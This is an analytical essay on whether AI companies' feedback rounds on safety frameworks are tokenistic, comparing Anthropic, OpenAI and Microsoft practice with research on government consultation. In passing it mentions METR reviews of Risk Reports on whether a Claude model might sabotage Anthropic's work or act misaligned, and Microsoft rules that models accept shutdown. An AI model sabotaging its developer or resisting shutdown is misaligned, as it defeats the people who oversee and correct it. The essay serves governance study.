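# Performative consultation on AI safety frameworks: what studies of government consultations predict

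## Consultation, tokenism and AI safety frameworks

Consultation means asking people outside a deciding body for their views on a decision that the body keeps the power to make. Whitehall runs about thirty consultations a month, according to Rhion Jones (2018) in *Public consultation is everywhere*. Jones is a founding director of the Consultation Institute, which trains British officials in consultation. The Defra Social Science Expert Group wrote in its *Review of Public Engagement* (2022) for the British environment ministry that governments seek public views to inform their decisions and sometimes to legitimise them.

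Some AI companies now do something similar. They publish a document that governs their models or their safety decisions and ask outsiders to comment on it, a process here called a "feedback round". These rounds raise a suspicion much older than AI, that the people in charge have already made up their minds and only want to be seen listening.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for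 halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do that would call for stronger protection. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Each threshold has its own safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous use), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model.

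Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The wording of these two levels has practical consequences. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type and was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

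At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold and what happens next, based on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. The report needs approval from the board and the LTBT only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, but not to showing outsiders a draft.

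Developers also publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and Microsoft's draft code. These set out how a model should act, whereas a safety framework governs the conduct of the company. More people can give an informed opinion on a behaviour specification. A schoolteacher, for example, can have a well-founded view on whether a chatbot should write a pupil's essay. Far fewer people can judge whether a given security standard would stop a well-funded thief from stealing a model, and some of the evidence they would need is secret. Tightening a safety framework can also delay a product, so the company has more to lose by agreeing with its critics.

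### Arnstein's ladder and the reply from practitioners

Much of the argument about sham consultation goes back to Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted the ways officials involve citizens into eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result.

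| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme or institution | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials negotiate and share the planning | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials judge the advice | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials invite opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings | Tokenism |
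| 3. Informing | Officials tell residents about their plans, with no channel back | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to correct the residents' attitudes | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Residents sit on rubber-stamp committees | Nonparticipation |

Arnstein accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step, but she objected that consultation by itself "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Officials get proof that they went through the motions, and residents have, in her phrase, "participated in participation". In New Haven, the director of a local anti-poverty agency told 300 mostly hostile residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning, then called for a show of hands on each component of a plan they had not helped write. An observer compared the vote to asking who favours motherhood. Surveys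 could also mislead, because people answered without knowing their options. Poor mothers repeatedly told interviewers that they wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein suggested that most of them might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was a possibility.

In a tokenistic consultation, people may speak but have no assurance that what they say will count. This definition concerns the rules, so a tokenistic consultation can still change a decision, as Arnstein's example from Denver shows. Planners there assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else in the neighbourhood would do. Although the residents had gained no power over the decision, the planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set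 up credit institutions instead.

She did not think that such luck was a substitute for power. Of the first seventy-five Model Cities only about fifteen reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those it came from angry demands by residents and not from the city's initiative. (She also conceded that the ladder was a simplification, that reality might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc.)

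People who run consultations for a living resent the charge of tokenism. In *The end of Tokenism*, Jones called it "a gross insult to hundreds of professional policy and communications staff" and said that consultations are no longer tokenistic, even if some used to be. Jones has a professional stake in saying so, and acknowledged in the 2018 essay that while many consultations are fine, others are little more than a sham. Jones's better argument is that because nobody can forecast a policy's effects exactly, consultation should expose the assumptions behind it to informed scrutiny. That requires the people in charge to be open to correction, but not to give up the decision.

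Academic critics have reached a similar view for different reasons. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, objected that Arnstein's ladder combines a scale of how much influence people have with a judgement that more is better. Fung argued that in some settings an advisory role suits the public better than control. If people are involved because, in John Dewey's image, the wearer of the shoe knows where it pinches, they need only complain. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, drew on health services in five countries and argued that Arnstein, by focusing only on power, overlooks the different kinds of knowledge that patients and professionals bring.

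These replies rebut the view that advice without power is worthless, which the Denver case already refutes. They don't really answer Arnstein's complaint about assurance. If a developer makes the final decision itself and promises nothing about the comments it receives, its consultation is tokenistic in her sense, even if its staff read every comment carefully.

### The counterfactual test

A consultation is performative if it is held to give the appearance of listening and the decision would have been the same without it. Testing this means comparing the final decision with the one the same people would have reached without the consultation. Outsiders can see only the published draft and the final decision, so they compare those instead. That comparison can make a consultation look more or less influential than it was.

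A consultation can affect a decision even if the final text is identical to the draft. Executives may have been leaning towards dropping a commitment to pause development until comments defending it persuaded them to keep it. Alternatively, the staff may have weighed every objection and rightly rejected each one, in which case the consultation was sincere but didn't change the outcome. Because a sincere consultation can make no difference, the definition also refers to appearances, and it is useful to ask whether a better argument would have changed the decision. If no argument could have, the consultation was for show, but it was genuine and merely unproductive if the staff would have moved a threshold on learning that it rested on a mistake, and no commenter found one. The answer depends largely on whether the consultation took place in the formative stage, when the decision-maker could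 still choose differently.

Even if the text changes after a consultation, the comments may not be the reason. Staff may have found the same fault on their own, lawyers may have insisted on the change, or someone inside the company may have wanted it all along. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year. If Anthropic had asked for feedback in the last month of that year and commenters had requested the same change, the new text would have looked like a concession to them.

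The size of a change matters as well as its cause. A substantive change alters what a document requires, permits or forbids, while other changes affect only its wording, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended its policy after readers pointed out two unclear passages. One was a threshold about doubling the pace of progress, which could have referred to either the abilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. On its update page, the company described neither amendment as a significant change of substance. It used much the same language in the policy's changelog, but acknowledged there that the new definition of the threshold involved "some substantive changes". The company credited its readers, so they probably did cause it to amend the policy, but it is harder to judge from the company's own descriptions how much they changed.

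Outsiders would have more evidence if the developer published a reasoned response stating what commenters asked for, what the developer accepted or refused, and why. This would still be weaker evidence than seeing *D\** itself, because a capable writer can give reasons for a decision that was never open to change.

### Four ways of asking outsiders

AI developers gather outside views through at least four channels, which differ in who speaks and in what the speakers can see.

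In open public comment, anyone may respond to a published text. Most public participation works this way, and Fung noted the drawback that participants select themselves and tend to be richer, better educated and more strongly opinionated than the public at large. They can raise points that the organiser never thought of, but they cannot test claims that rest on unpublished evidence.

A survey of a public sample addresses self-selection because the organiser picks respondents to resemble a population. Fung regarded random selection as the best guarantee of that resemblance. But respondents usually answer only the questions put to them, so whoever writes the questionnaire sets the options, as in Arnstein's playground example. A survey can show that most people want stricter rules on some use of a model, but it is a poor way to find a loophole in a threshold.

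Inviting experts to comment brings in people who could find loopholes, but it lets the developer choose its critics. Anthropic commits to "usually" seeking feedback on its Risk Reports from "trusted external parties" with relevant expertise. Any feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report, but the policy does not require anyone to publish that feedback.

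External review is assessment by selected outside experts who have access to non-public material. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions. The company asks them to publish their commentary within 30 days and lets them criticise it freely, provided they do not disclose confidential details. Reviewing organisations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the LTBT must approve the choice of reviewer. METR has carried out such reviews, including one of the automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report.

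This is by far the deepest access of the four, but the duty to provide it is narrow. A full review is compulsory only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk, or when the LTBT requests one. The review can also come late, because Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT, and only aims to have the review completed before those bodies consider the report. The reviewers assess the company's account of its risks, not a draft of the policy.

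A developer that confuses public surveys with expert review can take credit for more consultation than it has done. It might wrongly cite a thousand survey responses as evidence that specialists found its thresholds sound, or a thorough review by METR as evidence that the public had a say.

### From government to AI companies

Most research on government consultation is about open comment, and much of it covers the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. Parliament has also given British public bodies many duties to consult, and the courts, as Jones described, expect a proposal to contain enough detail for people to give it "intelligent consideration". Campaigners who dislike a decision regularly challenge the consultation in court.

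AI companies are in a different position from government agencies. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and its rules for amending the policy give outside commenters no role. Arnstein expected demands for participation to reach big business next, and thought the underlying issues were essentially the same wherever people without power try to make an institution respond to them. She may have been right, but findings about agencies that must answer comments and can be overruled by courts may not hold for companies that face neither pressure. The questions to settle are therefore whether the evidence from government applies to AI developers at all, and how a developer's decision-making would have to change for its feedback rounds to count, whether the developer or others wanted that change.

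## How AI developers collect outside views on their safety rules

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on a draft behaviour specification, a set of rules for its AI models. OpenAI ran a public survey on its own behaviour specification, the Model Spec, in 2025. Anthropic has issued five versions of its safety framework this year, and its published record of them lists no open comment period before any version took effect. Anthropic has instead shown a draft to some people privately, amended the framework after readers complained, and let outside experts review the Risk Reports it writes under the framework.

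### Who has a say in Anthropic's policy

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the only body that Anthropic must consult before it changes its policy. The board can adopt an amendment that the trustees dislike, but the trustees elect most of the board, which gives them leverage that an ordinary commenter lacks.

Anthropic has more detailed rules for feedback on its Risk Reports, but even these prioritize employees' comments over outsiders'. The company must collect comprehensive comments from its own staff on every report, but it doesn't have to ask outside experts. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report, they must pass the staff comments on to the board and the LTBT, but they don't have to pass on any comments from outside experts.

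About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could fault the company for publishing an amendment late, but not for failing to consult the public, which Anthropic never promised to do.

### The February rewrite

The most contested change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new version removed language calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers had taken this as a promise to pause development if the safeguards were not ready.

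Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They found that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. Anthropic had committed to adding, at a later stage, security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing a model. It turned this commitment into a recommendation to the whole industry. It also dropped a promise to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company describes as ambitious but not binding.

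How much of a promise Anthropic withdrew is debatable. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund were less troubled than some other critics, partly because of these exceptions and partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still thought the company had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. The current policy keeps a conditional version of the commitment. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

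Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old promise was making Anthropic's risk assessments worse. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. If staff declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would suffer badly, and he thought the public would gain little because competitors would carry on. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable judgements, but he expected more honest reports once an unwelcome finding no longer did the company so much harm.

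Williams and Freund largely accepted this reasoning, and came to prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they pointed out that the old commitment had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. They expect a much weaker public reaction if Anthropic now admits in a report that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also worried that other developers would copy the looser commitments and leave out the new reporting.

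Some people outside the small group drafting the policy saw it before February 24. Karnofsky said he received many questions while collecting private feedback on previews of the policy and its accompanying documents. Many readers of the previews worried about presentation, particularly that some audience would take away the wrong message. He did not say who the readers were, how many there were, whether they worked for Anthropic, or whether their feedback changed the text. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to an explanation.

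Anthropic asked for views on the most important revision of its framework, but nobody outside the company can tell what difference they made. Critics asked why Anthropic had not kept the old commitment until it needed the exception, and then invoked the exception publicly. Karnofsky leaned against this, because staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans and because other companies would learn from a last-minute retreat that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient. He conceded, however, that waiting would not obviously have been wrong. He also said that the threshold for compulsory external review should ideally be lower, and that it was not lower partly because the team had spent its time on other things. A good argument from outside might have changed either decision.

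### Four amendments by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in the next nineteen weeks. The table lists the main changes, taken from the policy's changelog and the company's update page, and any outside input that Anthropic or Karnofsky has acknowledged.

| Version | Effective date (2026) | Main changes | Acknowledged outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Complete rewrite | Private feedback on previews, from unnamed people |
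| 3.1 | April 2 | Clearer threshold for automated research; statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Remarks from readers of 3.0 |
| 3.2 | April 29 | LTBT can request external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings | None |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; new rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports | None |
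| 3.4 | July 8 | Threshold for automated research revised again; new rules on who sees unredacted Risk Reports and on disclosing redactions | "Further issues that have come up in discussion", with unnamed people |

Version 3.1 of the policy is the only one for which Anthropic credits readers, and they could comment only because the policy was already public and in force. Anthropic changed the text in response within 37 days of the rewrite. Commenting after publication seems to work reasonably well for correcting unclear wording. It is less promising for a decision like dropping the pause commitment, because Anthropic would have had to reverse that decision in public.

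The second clarification in version 3.1 shows how limited the readers' gains were. Williams and Freund had pointed out that version 3.0 left it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its own remaining commitments. In the amended text, Anthropic confirmed that it may pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic noted that it had always been free to do so, and the amendment does not require it to pause in any new situation.

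Some later changes also resemble things that Williams and Freund had asked for. They complained that independent review of Risk Reports happened only under narrow conditions, and in April Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to request one at any time. They also suggested requiring the board to approve the release of models above some level of capability, and committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals. Neither requirement appears in version 3.4. Anyone can compare the suggestions with the later text in this way, but Anthropic published no account of which proposals it had considered, and the LTBT or its own staff may have asked for the April change. (Karnofsky had said in February that a later version, perhaps 3.1, might refine the rule on external review, so the company was already thinking about it.)

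Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed, or if Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company reasoned that a steady trend might continue, and it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration. This clarification is a substantive change, because it rules out a situation that some readers might have counted as meeting the threshold. Anthropic explained its reasons clearly, but did not say whose discussion had raised the issue.

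In the same version of the policy, Anthropic reduced the number of employees entitled to read its Risk Reports in full. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to an unredacted copy. Now at least 200 employees must receive one, and the others with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change matters because Anthropic relies partly on its employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

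Anthropic's labels don't reliably show which changes deserved wider discussion. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal one. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The company called this a minor revision on its update page. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's protections, not from the few employees capable of theft. But according to Karnofsky, some people had believed that the standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, and they would hardly have considered the revision minor.

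Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quoted from it as the current policy.

### What outside reviewers changed

Outsiders' influence on Anthropic's Risk Reports is better documented than their influence on the policy itself. In March, METR (2026) published its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR had reviewed a version dated February 11 and then a revision it received from Anthropic on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

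Much the same thing happened with the automated research section of the February Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) released an original review and an updated one, and again expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

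Anthropic revised its description of a risk after METR reviewed it, which suggests that METR's comments had an effect, though Anthropic's staff may have found some of the faults themselves. Neither episode shows METR changing a decision about a model or a rule in the policy.

Anthropic also keeps some control over what reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a review by METR, drew only on the company's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy, which lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential. Those terms apply to the reviews that the policy requires, and this does not seem to have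 been one. The LTBT had not requested a review of the August report either, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work.

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it found. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, and had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't check.

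METR and Anthropic disagreed only narrowly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and considered the public version an understatement. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

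### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written article, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

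The filings leave it unclear whether METR prompted this decision. By Zinner's account, Anthropic had already warned investors in an earlier amendment that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR's researchers had been discussing the evidence with the company before they published, so they could have influenced the earlier wording too, or both groups could have been following the same data.

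The November finding does not seem to have triggered an external review by itself. Only a Risk Report or a request from the LTBT can make a review compulsory, and Anthropic announced the finding outside a Risk Report and did not attribute it to any existing model. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

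The drafting leaves a gap here, because Anthropic can meet the threshold through faster progress across the company but must hold a review only if a particular model has crossed it. Read narrowly, that would let the company declare the threshold met and still owe no review. I think the better reading is that the next Risk Report needs an external review, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party, whether or not the company redacts anything. The latest report was in August and the next is due by February 2027, so the question should come up by then.

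Anthropic has started giving some outsiders more access than its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They could spot problems while they are still easy to fix. But their job is to assess the company's models and conduct, and Amodei did not describe giving them a say over the framework. He also announced several voluntary safety measures that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Unless the company writes them into its policy, it can change them without following the amendment rule, including the requirement to consult the LTBT.

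### Microsoft's public consultation

Microsoft's approach in September was much closer to a government consultation. It published a complete draft of its code of conduct for AI models, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), and invited anyone to comment over six weeks ending in late October. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide its model development from 2027.

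The code applies to the models Microsoft builds itself, called MAI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, described it as a set of principles for model behaviour that includes bans on certain actions. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must, for example, accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal also reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. The company could therefore still change a rule without retraining a model that had learned the old one.

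These rules are relevant to severe risks because a model that resists shutdown could be dangerous. But they do not determine whether Microsoft must delay a release if tests show that a model does not follow them.

Microsoft promised a revised code by the end of the year. As of early December, there seems to have been no public news of the revision or of what the commenters said. Once the revision appears, anyone can compare it with the September draft, but the comparison will be much more useful if Microsoft also publishes the comments, or at least a reasoned response to them.

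Microsoft has also invited views on its wider handling of AI risk, but without giving commenters a draft to respond to or a decision to influence. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe how they govern AI, the company welcomed feedback from policymakers and the "AI ecosystem" to inform its future work.

### OpenAI and the other developers

After its 2025 survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI published which of the resulting proposals it had accepted, deferred or refused. This is closer to a reasoned response than anything in Anthropic's changelog, because people can see which requests failed. But the survey was about how models should behave, so it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would accept outside criticism of its Preparedness Framework.

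Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. A framework can show whether a company has promised to consult outsiders about changes, but a company that made no such promise may still have sent drafts to academics, officials or other developers. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does not mention that it was previewed, and Karnofsky mentioned the previews only in passing, while explaining why he would not answer every question about how Anthropic had presented the change. A missing record therefore does not show that a developer asked nobody, or that no developer has ever held an open round on a safety framework before adopting it.

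## When in the decision the consultation opens

A decision gets harder to change the longer people work on it. Suppose a developer worries that someone might steal one of its models. At first, its staff could restrict who has access, build stronger defences, delay the model or accept the risk. By the time they have a draft, they have probably chosen a security standard, the engineers have estimated its cost, and the product team has accepted it in return for a later deadline. If an outsider now points out that the standard doesn't cover dishonest employees, the company would have to redo the estimates and reopen the argument about the deadline to fix it, whereas acting on the same comment a few months earlier would have taken almost no work.

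A draft also narrows what people discuss. Once it contains a security standard, commenters argue about whether the standard is high enough, and a suggestion to delay the model instead seems off topic. These effects can occur even when staff consult in good faith. They can read every comment carefully and still find that most would take too much work to act on.

### How a US rule takes shape

American agencies do much of their thinking about a rule before they publish anything. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski's *Democratizing Rule Development*, which draws on interviews with dozens of agency officials, divides this early work into agenda setting, early development and advanced development. The table shows the steps from there to the final text.

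| Stage | What the agency does | What becomes hard to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Chooses which problems to work on | Whether to act at all |
| Early development | Gathers information and identifies options | The definition of the problem |
| Advanced development | Chooses among the remaining options and drafts a proposal | The main approach |
| Clearance | Obtains approval inside the agency and, for significant rules, from the White House | Bargains between offices |
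| Notice and comment | Publishes the proposal and takes comments | Anything that would require a second proposal |
| Final rule | Publishes the text and its response to comments, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect | Almost everything, short of an amendment or a lawsuit |

Officials are most open-minded in the first two stages, when they know least about the problem. By the clearance stage they have a text to defend. The White House completes most of its reviews within 60 days, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, and its officials will meet members of the public who ask. But few people outside organised interest groups are likely to know that a draft has reached this point. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* (2009) noted that some observers think the most critical decisions come before this review.

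The law makes late changes even harder. A court can strike down a final rule that is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, because nobody had a chance to comment on the new parts. An agency that accepts a far-reaching comment may therefore have to publish a second proposal and hold another comment period. It must also give reasoned answers to significant comments, so it has good reason to prepare its defence before anyone objects. These rules are meant to make comments count, but they also encourage agencies to finish most of their thinking before asking for comments. An AI developer can rewrite a draft without these legal risks, but it still has to deal with its own estimates, deadlines and internal bargains.

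### What officials settle before they publish

William West, who studies public administration at Texas A&M University, supervised one of the few studies of how agencies develop their proposals. Seven students read agency documents, sent an electronic questionnaire to staff who had worked on a large sample of rules, and interviewed senior career officials by telephone. The questionnaire largely failed because few people replied and two agencies ordered their staff not to respond. West described the study as exploratory in testimony printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *The 60th Anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2006).

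West testified that officials usually feel confident in a proposal before they invite public comment. By then they have at least tentatively decided how to define the problem and which solutions to rule out. An important proposal sometimes comes with a book-length document justifying it. West thought agencies could hardly change such a proposal fundamentally, given the work they had already put in and the risk of having to invite comments again.

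Outsiders often take part before an agency publishes a proposal, but usually because the agency invited them or they approached it. Some agencies keep talking to outsiders throughout. Others stop after collecting general views, just before they work out a specific proposal, when outsiders could still help them choose between the remaining options. An agency can also publish an advance notice asking everyone for views before it has a proposal. West had no precise count but estimated that agencies use these notices for well under 5 percent of rules.

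This evidence comes mostly from officials describing their own work, and West stressed how much practice varied between agencies. His earlier study, *Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making* (2004), points the same way. It examined 42 rules, and agencies had spent more than four years on average developing each proposal. West concluded that comments can tell officials what affected people want, but that the procedure has only a limited effect on agencies' responsiveness.

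Agencies are more positive about the comment period. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 program offices for *Federal Rulemaking* (2020). Almost all of them said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. This could be true of an office that had moved a deadline in one rule and dropped a reporting duty in another, while keeping the main approach of both. The survey is therefore consistent with West, who accepted that agencies sometimes alter proposals in line with comments, but it is evidence against the view that nothing can change after publication.

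### Who reaches the agency first

If an agency makes its main choices early, it matters who is talking to it at that stage. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counted the people who contacted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it proposed ninety rules on toxic air pollution. Each rule covered a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Law students coded every letter, call and meeting in the agency's records.

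Before proposing each rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and exchanged another 86 written communications with companies through formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7, so they had none on at least a quarter of the rules. The EPA had more than twice as many informal contacts with industry as it later received comments from everyone.

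Much of this has an innocent explanation, because the EPA had to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry could achieve, and the companies had most of that information. One official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whom Wagner and colleagues quote, that without such help the agency would write ridiculous rules from textbooks. But companies also used their access to shape the rules. An executive told Coglianese about spending some nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and giving it to the agency well before the official process began, and said it had "a tremendous impact."

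Wagner and colleagues measured access, not influence. They had no earlier versions to compare with the published proposals, so they could not tell what the 84 contacts had changed. The EPA did not have to record early contacts, so the true numbers are probably higher. Former employees suggested that the agency had logged contacts without much regard to who made them, so record-keeping probably does not explain the imbalance.

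Researchers could study the later stage, public comment, by comparing each proposed rule with the final version. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to about 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. This is partly because industry wrote most of the comments. But the EPA also rejected more than half of the requests to strengthen a rule, compared with about a third of the requests to weaken one.

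Timing may be part of the reason. Adding a requirement can take people by surprise and force the agency to publish a second proposal, whereas deleting one rarely does. Wagner and colleagues also suggested that public-interest groups may have asked for bigger changes. Their coders sometimes agreed poorly on how to classify these changes, and the study could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. If timing is the explanation, a late consultation is better at removing obligations than at adding them, which is worrying when the rules concern safety.

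### Comments invited after adoption

Agencies sometimes skip the proposal and invite comments only when they publish the final rule. This is the closest public parallel to a developer that publishes a safety framework on the day it takes effect and then listens to its readers. Agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found, though they did not invite comments on all of them. (A major rule is typically one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year.)

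GAO looked closely at 123 of these rules. The agencies had invited comments on 77 of them, and had at least some discretion over all 77. GAO then checked what had happened by the end of June 2012.

| Outcome | Rules |
|---|---|
| Agency invited comments after issuing the rule | 77 |
| Agency published no follow-up rule or response | 26 |
| Agency published a follow-up rule | 51 |
| Agency changed the text in the follow-up rule | 31 |

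At least fifteen of the 26 rules without a follow-up had received comments. One defined a pre-existing condition for the purposes of the 2010 health care law and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of these concerned a single aspect of the rule, and that the comments had informed later guidance. There was no published response where commenters could learn this. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond in such cases. The office disagreed at the time, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

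More encouragingly, when agencies published a follow-up rule, they changed the text in about 60 percent of cases, most often in response to comments, and GAO wrote that the changes were often substantive. For example, the Department of Homeland Security removed two provisions from a rule on screening air cargo after commenters objected. The change took almost two years, during which the original rule was in force.

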